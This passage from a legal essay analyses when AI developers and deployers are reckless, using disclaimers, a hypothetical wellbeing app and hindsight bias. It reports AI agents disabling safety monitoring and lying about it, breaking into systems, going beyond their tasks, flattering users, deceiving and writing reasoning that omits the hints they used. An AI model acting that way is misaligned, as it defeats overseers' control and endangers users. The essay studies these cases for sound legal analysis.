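A warning helps a company by showing that it took care, but it also proves that the company knew of the risk. In *Walters*, OpenAI argued that its disclaimers ruled out any inference of reckless disregard. Tesla's warnings did not prevent an award of punitive damages in *Benavides*, perhaps because the company had evidence that drivers ignored them.

A specific warning protects users better than a vague one, but it is also stronger evidence that the company knew of the danger. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" reveals almost nothing about what OpenAI knew and gives users almost nothing to act on. If the pharmacy's chatbot displayed the message "Do not rely on this chatbot to combine medicines", customers would be better protected, but the chain could no longer claim that it hadn't thought of the danger. A lawyer might therefore prefer the vague version. Courts should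 give that version little credit as evidence of care, especially where the company knew enough to write a better one.

Disclaimers may also become less effective. Inforrm, a British media law blog, points out that as people trust AI more, they are less likely to check its answers, whatever the disclaimer says. A company that advertises its chatbot as reliable would find it especially hard to argue that users should have believed the disclaimer.

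#### What developers tell the public

Developers give more detail in system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what problems they found. In its *GPT-4o System Card* of August 2024, OpenAI reported that people in early tests had spoken to the model as though they were forming a bond with it, and said the subject needed further study. This shows that OpenAI knew about emotional attachment well before the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users. But the card came out three months after GPT-4o's launch, so it doesn't prove what OpenAI knew when it released the model.

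A year later OpenAI described a more dangerous failure. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, it said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later.

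The statement identifies how the system fails, and OpenAI could hardly have missed which users were most at risk. In a case about a long conversation after that date, a claimant would have to prove that somebody responsible for the product knew about the weakness and that the company's response was inadequate, but not that OpenAI itself knew. The statement is less conclusive for earlier deaths. OpenAI said it had learned of the problem "over time", which suggests that some people at OpenAI knew before August. A court would want the first internal report of the problem and the names of those who received it.

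#### The agent disclosures of 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later it described two more recent cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In these cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it.

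These disclosures show that by late October OpenAI knew its agents sometimes exceeded their instructions and interfered with monitoring. If it gave a similar agent similar access in November, it could not say the same behaviour was unexpected. But an October account of something an agent did in June does not show that OpenAI knew about it in June. The company found the Medicare breach, for example, only by going through old records.

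OpenAI said the two later cases might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. The lack of an explanation is a weak defence to recklessness, which requires awareness of a risk, not an understanding of its cause. A landlord who has seen a boiler catch fire twice knows it is dangerous even if he doesn't know which valve is faulty. If anything, a company that can't explain the behaviour should be more cautious, because it can't be confident that it has fixed the problem.

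#### How a warning reaches the deployer

A warning from the developer can also give the deployer knowledge. Suppose the developer of the pharmacy's model states in its system card that the model approved dangerous combinations of medicines in 4.5 per cent of tests. The mistake is then a known failure mode for the pharmacy chain too. If a manager at the chain reads that page and launches the chatbot with no further checks, she is in a worse position than if the developer had not disclosed the problem.

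The developer can say that it warned the company best able to protect customers. American courts accept a similar argument from makers of prescription drugs, who can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. That argument works because doctors understand the warnings and see the patients. The developer's argument would be weaker if the figure appeared only on page 140 of a document that the company had no reason to open, or if the developer knew that the company was ignoring it.

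Publication doesn't prove that the right person at the deployer read the warning. An email to the chain's product manager that quotes the figure is much better evidence, and a signed acknowledgement is better still. The deployer can also point to differences between its system and the one that failed. The OpenAI agents that broke into the Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, so a company that uses a public model has learned less about its own product than the headlines suggest.

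### What the decision to release adds

A release decision matters because someone who knew about a danger and could have delayed, restricted or fixed the product chose what to do with that knowledge. Knowledge alone is not wrongful. The developer's tester, for example, knew about the paracetamol mistake and did what a tester should.

#### Shortened testing

Cutting tests short may show that a company wanted to launch quickly and accepted more uncertainty. How much more depends on the tests. If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 independent trials, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that it gives them less than about once in 1,000 answers. After only 300 clean trials, the limit is about one in 100. If customers ask a million questions a week, that raises the upper limit from about 1,000 dangerous answers a week to about 10,000.

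A manager who understands this and stops at 300 has knowingly accepted more uncertainty, but she wasn't necessarily reckless, because she might have had other evidence that the chatbot was safe. A court should ask what the cancelled tests were meant to find and whether anyone had already seen signs of it. Florida's allegation that OpenAI squeezed months of evaluation of GPT-4o into a week would be far more serious if the missing weeks would have been spent testing conversations with suicidal users rather than the model's Portuguese.

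#### Access for vulnerable people

Releasing a product to a new group can turn a tolerable error into a serious one. Suppose the pharmacy chain knows about the paracetamol mistake and then promotes its chatbot to patients of its liver clinic. The software hasn't changed, but the chain has chosen to offer it to the people the mistake is most likely to hurt.

A company may know that teenagers use its chatbot without being aware of a particular danger to them. It may also have a good reason to serve a vulnerable group, since vulnerable people often have the most to gain. Evidence that the company rejected an age limit, a pharmacist's review or a more cautious model to keep its user numbers up would be much more damaging.

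#### Continued sale after notice

A company can reconsider its decision to launch every day afterwards. If the tester's report reaches the manager on 3 March and the chatbot is still answering medicine questions on 3 April, she has had a month to switch off that feature. The case against her gets stronger each week, unless she spent the time doing something useful, such as reproducing the fault and testing a fix. A company cannot investigate every complaint overnight, and some complaints turn out to be wrong.

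This is why *Keene* could become more important than *Walters*. ChatGPT's story about Walters appeared in one man's conversation and apparently did not appear again. If Keene's allegations are true, Google apologised for an error and was still publishing it about a year later.

#### The release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) also reports that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

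This looks like the opposite of OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to launch the flattering version of GPT-4o because users liked it, despite its testers' doubts. In the later case, OpenAI let bad test results override its launch plans. That is good evidence of care but not proof of pure motives, since customers would also have disliked a deceptive agent that strayed from its task.

Claimants can also compare the decision with later releases. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If its test scores for deception turned out to be similar, a claimant could ask why a problem that was unacceptable in September had become acceptable two months later. If the scores were much better, they would help OpenAI. Either way, the company can no longer suggest that it could not measure the problem or had no practical choice but to release.

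Deciding not to release a model doesn't address the risk from using it internally, and the attack on Hugging Face happened through internal use. If OpenAI's staff continued to use GPT-6.1 Astra, the failed tests would be evidence that they knew about its tendencies when they decided what it could access.

### Whether punishing knowledge discourages testing

If lawyers can use test reports to prove recklessness, a cynical company might write fewer of them. Suppose one pharmacy chain asks its chatbot 5,000 questions about medicines, finds ten dangerous answers, fixes eight and launches with the other two recorded but unfixed. A rival tests nothing and launches a much worse chatbot. When customers of both end up in hospital, the lawyers suing the first chain can use its test records as evidence, while the rival's manager can truthfully say she didn't know her chatbot gave dangerous answers.

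This is a real problem, but the folder can also protect the first chain. OpenAI won *Walters* largely because it could show what it had done to reduce errors. The chain could likewise prove that it looked for dangerous answers, fixed most of them and perhaps sent the remaining questions to a pharmacist. The rival would have no such evidence when customers sued it for negligence, and it would struggle to explain why a pharmacy never tested questions about medicines.

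Negligence usually leads only to compensation, however, so the rival could still escape punishment. The doctrine of wilful blindness allows punishment in some of these cases. A manager might strongly suspect that the chatbot is giving dangerous advice and tell her testers to report only by phone and leave out anything about medicines. She would probably have taken the deliberate steps that the US Supreme Court requires. But the doctrine doesn't cover a manager who never suspected anything, so it discourages companies from abandoning an investigation more than it encourages them to start one.

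A legal duty to test is a better answer, because developers can't then choose to stay ignorant. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and to report serious incidents. If a developer skips the evaluation, a regulator can penalise it without having to prove what the results would have been. A developer could still choose easy tests, so the duty works best when the regulator specifies some of the tests or outsiders carry them out.

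Legislators could also limit how prosecutors use the results. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential scheme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not use those reports to punish them. A similar rule might protect an AI company that reports a fault promptly and acts on it. It should not protect a company that reports a fault but keeps selling the product unchanged, because companies could then gain immunity just by filing a report.

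## Judging whether the evidence amounts to recklessness

In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a language model that another company plans to use in a new wellbeing app for people who feel low. The developer's testers posed as distressed users in 2,000 long conversations. In eight of them, or 0.4 per cent, the model gave dangerous advice, such as telling someone to stop taking prescribed medication. The app will have about 60,000 such conversations a month, so about 240 of them can be expected to contain dangerous advice. Engineers are working on a fix that would cut the rate to 0.05 per cent, or about 30 conversations a month, but they need two more weeks to finish it.

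The developer's launch committee, which its chief executive chairs, reads all these figures and releases the model on schedule because a rival is about to launch. It then moves the engineers to another project without setting a date for the fix. One of the testers has emailed the figures to the deployer's chief executive, who has already paid for advertising and launches the app anyway. A month later a user follows the model's advice and nearly dies. Prosecutors charge both companies with recklessly endangering her.

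### Applying the elements of recklessness

#### Awareness

Both chief executives read the figures, but 0.4 per cent is easy to underestimate. The figure of 240 a month is much harder to dismiss, and calculating it requires both the rate the developer measured and the number of conversations the deployer forecast. The most useful documents for a prosecutor are therefore those that combine the two, which here are the committee's papers and the tester's email.

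The defence could point out that the estimate is rough. Eight failures in 2,000 conversations are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.17 and 0.79 per cent, or roughly 100 to 470 dangerous conversations a month. The testers may also have pushed the model harder than real users would. But to be reckless, the executives had to be aware of a risk; they did not have to know its exact size. Even 100 dangerous conversations a month is alarming.

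The prosecution could say that both companies knew some users would get dangerous advice. Injury was less certain, so recklessness is the natural charge for it.

#### Whether the risk was substantial

Suppose one dangerous conversation in 60 leads to a serious injury. The prosecution would correctly say that the companies expected four serious injuries a month, and the defence would also be correct in saying that the chance of a serious injury was one in 15,000 per conversation.

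The monthly total can mislead, because any large enough organisation can predict that it will hurt somebody. A national ambulance service knows that its drivers will eventually kill a pedestrian, and nobody thinks it reckless for that reason alone. A smaller app with the same fault and 600 conversations a month would cause a serious injury only about once every two years on average, but it would treat each user no better.

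An app's size matters when a precaution takes the same work however many people it protects. The engineers need two weeks to finish the fix whether the app has 600 conversations a month or 60,000, so the larger app's developer has less excuse for going without it. A one in 15,000 chance is small, but a jury could reasonably call the risk substantial because the harm could be death and the people exposed to it are already vulnerable.

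#### Whether anything justified it

The companies had more than two options. The table shows what each would mean over the first year, with two weeks counted as half a month.

| Decision | Conversations with dangerous advice in the first year |
| --- | --- |
| Launch now and never install the fix | 2,880 |
| Launch now and install the fix after two weeks | 465 |
| Wait two weeks and launch with the fix | 345 |

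The app may also do a lot of good, and distressed users would miss about 30,000 conversations if the company waited two weeks for the fix. Waiting would avoid 120 dangerous conversations, or about two serious injuries, compared with launching now and installing the fix in two weeks. If the app prevents one serious injury for every 15,000 conversations, launching now would also prevent about two, and the harm and benefit would balance. If it prevents more than that, launching now with a fix on the way is better for users overall. A company could therefore be justified in not waiting, but only if it had good evidence at launch that its app helps people.

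This reasoning can't justify abandoning the fix, because the companies would have kept nearly all of the year's benefits and avoided 2,535 dangerous conversations if they had waited two weeks.

Other people might use the app only to plan their week or get to sleep. Their benefits count only if the companies had to expose distressed users to danger in order to provide them. If the deployer could have served everyone else and sent people in distress to a crisis line for two weeks, the benefits to everyone else do not justify the risk. (No filter would catch every distressed user, so some of the risk would remain.)

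#### Whether it was a gross departure from reasonable conduct

American lawyers often describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand, which Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, explain. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of an injury without it and L is the loss if the injury happens.

Suppose, for illustration, that each serious injury is valued at $1 million and that waiting costs $1.8 million, including the benefits users lose. If the alternative to waiting is to launch now and install the fix in two weeks, waiting prevents about $2 million of harm. Launching now is then negligent, but only narrowly, and a narrow misjudgement is not a gross departure from what a law-abiding person would do. If the alternative is never to install the fix, waiting prevents about 42 injuries in a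 year, and that harm is more than twenty times the cost of preventing it.

Jurors in a criminal trial don't have to make this calculation, and some would object to putting a price on injuries. They would probably pay more attention to how the committee behaved. Its conduct would look worse if the developer's own rules barred the release of models with a failure rate above 0.1 per cent, or if the committee spent only two minutes on the subject. The rival's launch explains the hurry to release, but it doesn't explain the most damaging fact, which is that the committee took the engineers off the fix.

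On these facts both companies look reckless. The developer knew what the app was for, which weakens any argument that the deployer chose to expose its own users. The deployer could have waited for the repaired version, even if it had no way to repair the model itself. If the committee had kept the engineers at work and installed the fix two weeks later, the case would be much closer to negligence.

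### Changing one fact at a time

The table gives the most likely result under each attribution rule when only one fact changes. The last column covers what could be proved from a company's culture without relying on what its senior people knew.

| What changes | Company | Identification | Aggregation | Corporate culture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Developer | Reckless | Reckless, with no need to combine knowledge | Possible: it dropped the fix to meet other deadlines |
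| | Deployer | Reckless | Reckless, with no need to combine knowledge | Weak evidence from a single launch |
| The test result never reached the launch committee | Developer | Not reckless | Knew the failure rate, but probably not reckless | Possible if staff routinely held back bad results |
| | Deployer | Reckless | Reckless | Weak |
| Nobody ran the test | Developer | Not reckless, unless the committee already suspected the fault | Not reckless: no knowledge to combine | Possible if it habitually skipped such tests, but closer to negligence |
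| | Deployer | Not reckless | Not reckless | Weak |
| The deployer deleted a safeguard from the system prompt | Developer | Reckless about the original risk only | Reckless about the original risk only | No change |
| | Deployer | Reckless, and more clearly so | Reckless | Strong: it removed a protection to keep people talking |
| Nobody told the deployer about the test | Developer | Reckless, and more clearly so | Reckless | Stronger if it usually hid faults from customers |
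| | Deployer | Not reckless | Not reckless: the developer's knowledge is not its own | Weak, unless it made a habit of not asking |

#### The result that never reached the committee

If a team leader at the developer received the test report and did not pass it on, the committee did not know of the danger. The deployer's chief executive still knew of it, because the tester had emailed the figures, so the deployer's leaders would know more about the model than the developer's leaders.

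Prosecutors should ask why the team leader didn't pass the report on. If the team leader forgot, the developer was probably just careless. But if the team leader understood the danger and withheld the report to protect the launch date, they may have been reckless. An American federal court could attribute that recklessness to the developer under respondeat superior, however junior the team leader was.

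#### The test that nobody ran

Without the test, nobody at either company knew the failure rate. Both may have been negligent, since the app was intended for distressed people. Recklessness would depend on other warnings, such as the same failure in an earlier version of the model. Aggregating what several uninformed people knew would not produce a warning.

#### The deleted safeguard

The developer supplied a system prompt instruction for the model to offer a crisis line and bring in a human counsellor when a user seemed to be in danger. Its testers measured the 0.4 per cent failure rate with that instruction in place. The deployer's product manager deletes the instruction because it cuts conversations short, and the chief executive approves. The failure rate rises to 1.2 per cent, or 720 conversations a month.

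Neither company has measured the new rate, but the deployer knew what the line was for and removed the protection for commercial reasons, as the Australian college did in *Productivity Partners*. If the product manager had acted alone, the deletion could not be attributed to the deployer's leadership under the identification doctrine, but the chief executive's knowledge of the original rate would still be enough.

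The developer remains responsible for launching with a rate of 0.4 per cent, but 480 of the 720 dangerous conversations now result from the deletion. If we know only that an injury followed one of the 720, the deletion is the more likely cause. The developer would have a good defence to a claim for that injury unless it knew about the deletion and kept supplying the model.

#### The deployer that nobody warned

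If the tester had not sent the email, the deployer would have known how many distressed people used its app but not how often the model failed them. Aggregation does not attribute a supplier's knowledge to its customer.

Withholding the figures makes the developer's position worse, because the deployer could have waited or added its own protections. The deployer may not stay innocent for long, because once ten users have complained about similar advice, it has its own evidence of the fault and has to decide whether to keep the app running.

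Aggregation does not change a single verdict in the table, because combining facts still does not supply the awareness that recklessness requires.

### How specific the foreseen risk must be

#### Gervais and Nay's argument

Gervais and Nay argue that recklessness is becoming easier to prove as evidence accumulates about how AI agents behave. In their experiments, agents kept pursuing their goals despite sabotage, and they invented false constraints when negotiating. Gervais and Nay think such findings make it harder for a company to say it had no idea its system might act similarly. They expect courts to judge more releases in high-risk fields, such as finance and healthcare, by the standard of recklessness. Negligence might then apply mainly to new industries or capabilities whose risks nobody has yet documented.

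One objection is that knowing a system is unpredictable is different from being aware of a particular risk. An executive who says "nobody knows what it will do" might be thinking of a rude joke, a wrong date or a death. If general awareness of unpredictability were enough, every company that released a language model would count as having been aware of the risk of every harm the model later caused. However, Gervais and Nay say that their findings would not make every deployment reckless.

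They also argue both that developers know their systems may behave unpredictably and that, as the experiments showed, an agent facing an obstacle will fairly predictably look for another way round. The predictable tendency is much better evidence of developers' awareness. A company that gives a capable agent a difficult goal, internet access and a weak barrier can foresee that the agent may get past the barrier, especially since the break-ins of 2026.

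The same experiments prove little about the wellbeing app. A developer who sees an agent persist in building a web server learns almost nothing about whether a chatbot will advise a distressed person to stop taking medication. If nobody had tested the app's model, a record of earlier chatbots giving bad advice in long conversations would help a prosecutor much more. Even relevant research helps prove awareness only if somebody at the company knew about it.

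#### Knowing the harm but not how it will happen

The objection about unpredictability goes too far if it requires a company to foresee exactly what will go wrong. Someone who picks unfamiliar mushrooms and serves them to guests can be aware that the guests may be poisoned, because the danger is well known, even though they cannot name the poison or say which guest will fall ill.

The definition of the offence determines how specific the defendant's awareness of the risk must be. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the defendant must have disregarded the risk of the result the offence specifies. For manslaughter that is death, and for reckless endangerment it is danger of death or serious injury. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the defendant foresaw the particular conversation or medicine involved.

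How a company uses a model can make a vague worry specific. Someone who releases an unpredictable chatbot to help with crosswords has little reason to think about death, but someone who offers the same chatbot to people in despair does, and probably realises what a bad answer could do. Gervais and Nay's argument is most convincing in cases like the second.

The executives may never have thought that far. *Opaque Recklessness* (Ferzan, 2001) discusses people who know that their conduct is risky but do not think through the harms it might cause. A committee would fit this description if it agreed the model was "a bit wild" and launched it without asking what that might mean for a suicidal user. Ferzan thinks this state of mind falls outside the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of recklessness, so to punish it as recklessness, legislators would have to widen the definition or create a new category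 of fault.

Whether they should is disputed. Simons reports in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* that *Crime and Culpability*, a 2009 book by Larry Alexander and Ferzan, takes the strict position that punishment should always require conscious awareness of risk. *Awareness and the recklessness/negligence distinction* asks whether awareness is the right way to distinguish recklessness from negligence. It seems odd to treat a committee more leniently because it did not finish its reasoning. But companies do many things that everyone present would call risky, and a crime that covered all of them would be very broad.

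#### A proposal for negligence law

Foreseeability is also debated in compensation claims. In many American states, a judge can dismiss a negligence claim early if the harm was not foreseeable enough for the defendant to have owed the victim a duty of care. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that schedules operations at a hospital and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list. The patient dies, and the developer argues that nobody could have predicted how its software would interact with the hospital's data. In a state where judges examine foreseeability case by case when deciding whether there was a duty, that argument could end the claim before a jury hears it.

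Abungu would stop developers from winning this way by having courts treat any personal injury from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an autonomous agent as a foreseeable kind of harm. The developer would therefore owe a duty of care. A misaligned agent is one that pursues something its developer did not intend. A jury would still decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care and whether the injury was too remote from its conduct. Herbosch (2025) stresses in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI systems can act in ways their developers neither program nor entirely foresee. According to Abungu, Herbosch also thinks it should be enough that the category of harm was foreseeable.

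The main argument for finding recklessness is that developers chose to make their systems hard to predict. They could have used simpler models whose workings people can follow, but preferred more accurate ones. They also chose to train agents by rewarding results, without specifying how to handle every situation. Critics can reply that unpredictability is inherent in the technology, that developers spend heavily on research to understand their models, and that the whole industry uses the same methods. Abungu answers that much of that research is an attempt to repair a problem the developers created, and that courts have often found common industry practices careless.

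This answer is not quite enough for a chatbot, because no simple, transparent model can hold an open-ended conversation. The developer could only choose whether to offer an opaque model for this purpose. But that was still a choice, and the developer knew more about the model than the injured person did.

Another objection, from the American legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, is that making people pay for unforeseeable harm will not make them more careful, since they cannot guard against harm they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that juries would still consider foreseeability later in the case, and that compensating injured people is worthwhile in itself. The reply is persuasive because the proposal removes only one of the developer's opportunities to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

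The proposal covers agents that work with little or no human supervision, so a chatbot that only talks might fall outside it. If a court extended the proposal to the wellbeing app, it would matter most in the version where nobody ran the test. The injured user could sue the developer without proving that anyone should have predicted this particular advice, and the jury would decide whether a careful developer would have tested for it.

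Prosecutors could not use the same rule to prove recklessness, because it does not show that anyone at the company expected the harm.

### Common errors in reading the evidence

#### Hindsight

After an injury, the warning that preceded it looks much clearer than it did at the time. Kamin and Rachlinski measured this effect with 76 Stanford students, who watched a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth. An operator could raise the bridge in winter to stop ice and debris from damming the river. Hiring the operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the chance of a flood was more than 10 per cent a year.

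One group of students had to decide in advance whether the city should hire the operator, and only 6 of 25 (24 per cent) said yes. The others heard that the city had not hired one and that a flood had followed, and 29 of 51 (57 per cent) found the city liable. They did so although they had essentially the same evidence about the risk and were told to judge the probability as it stood before the flood.

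A warning from the judge made no significant difference. The judge told about half of the students who knew of the flood that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. Of the 25 students who heard this warning, 14 (56 per cent) found the city liable, compared with 15 of the 26 (58 per cent) who did not hear it.

The experiment was small, and its participants decided alone, without the discussion a jury would have. One group was also planning for the future while the other was assigning blame, which may account for some of the difference. But expertise doesn't seem to fully protect against the bias, since *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports a similar one among judges in a criminal case. Warnings may still help, as Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, describes an instruction to jurors as promising.

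All this research concerns negligence. In a trial for recklessness, hindsight could mislead the jury in two ways, by making the risk look larger and by making it seem that the executives must have noticed it. The committee's papers might have listed forty failure rates, several of them higher than 0.4 per cent. The defence should show the jury the whole list, because once a user has nearly died, only one of the forty seems to matter.

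An investigator could also give the documents to outside experts without revealing what happened, and ask whether they would have launched the system. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the studies that reduced hindsight bias had people write down reasons why things might have turned out differently, while their own students only had to imagine a different outcome.

Good luck can also make conduct look less reckless than it was. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent. Launching the wellbeing app would have been just as reckless if every user had ignored the bad advice.

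#### Treating a bad outcome as proof of a bad aim

*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias, the tendency to assume that people who cause accidents were careless. People can go further and assume that whoever caused the harm wanted it. The user's family might read the conversation and conclude that the model was trying to hurt her, or that the developer had built it to exploit people like her.

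The failure rate is evidence against the first conclusion, since a model that set out to harm distressed people would presumably do so more often than once in 250 conversations. But a model that always tries to agree with users could also cause harm this rarely, because agreeing is dangerous mainly when a user proposes something dangerous. An investigator should therefore compare the eight failed test conversations with successful ones in which users also proposed something dangerous. If the model went along with most of these proposals, it has a habit of agreeing, but if it resisted nearly all of them, the eight failures need another explanation.

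The second conclusion needs evidence about people. The committee wanted to launch before a rival, but nothing in the case suggests that it wanted anyone to get hurt, so the charge is recklessness rather than a more serious one.

#### Reading one document alone

A message that looks damning by itself may look harmless in context. Suppose investigators find that the developer's chief executive wrote, "Ship it, we'll deal with the crazies later." The previous message might show that the subject was a trial for 50 employees, and that "the crazies" were journalists who kept asking for early access.

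A reassuring document can be equally misleading. A signed form might record that the committee "reviewed all safety results", while the calendar shows a six-minute meeting covering nine products.

The best precaution is a timeline with a row for each person, showing when they received each warning, any sign that they read it, what they said about it and what they could have decided. Gaps are informative too. If the committee's minutes discuss every item in the report except the dangerous advice, investigators should find out whether nobody raised it or somebody left it out of the minutes.

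#### Treating the model's explanation as a confession

The family's lawyer might ask the chatbot why it gave the advice, and it might reply, "I was designed to keep her talking." Courts give weight to a human confession because people usually know something about their own motives and rarely invent facts that could send them to prison. Neither reason applies to a chatbot. It normally has no memory of how it produced the earlier reply, and it can make up an admission, as the one in *Starbuck* may have done.

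Anyone can test how reliable such an answer is. The lawyer could ask the chatbot "Were you trying to keep her talking?" 100 times and "Were you trying to protect the company from a lawsuit?" another 100 times. If it answers yes 80 times to the first question and 75 times to the second, its answers mostly reflect what the questioner suggested.

The reasoning that some models write before they answer or act is better evidence, because it can influence what they do next. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents reportedly called their own conduct "out of scope and unethical" while they were working. But written reasoning can leave out factors that affected what the model did. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, put hints about the answers into multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

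Investigators can still use a model's explanation as a lead. If the chatbot's explanation is that it was designed to keep people talking, they can check the training records for a reward for longer conversations and the system prompt for an instruction to prolong them. If they find either, that record is the evidence, and the chatbot's explanation adds little.

The timing of a model's explanation of its behavior can matter more than whether the explanation is true. If the model told a tester before the launch that it would say anything to keep a lonely person talking, and the tester reported this to the committee, the committee had been warned. The committee might have had good reason to doubt the model's account of itself, but it could have checked by reading the model's replies to lonely people.
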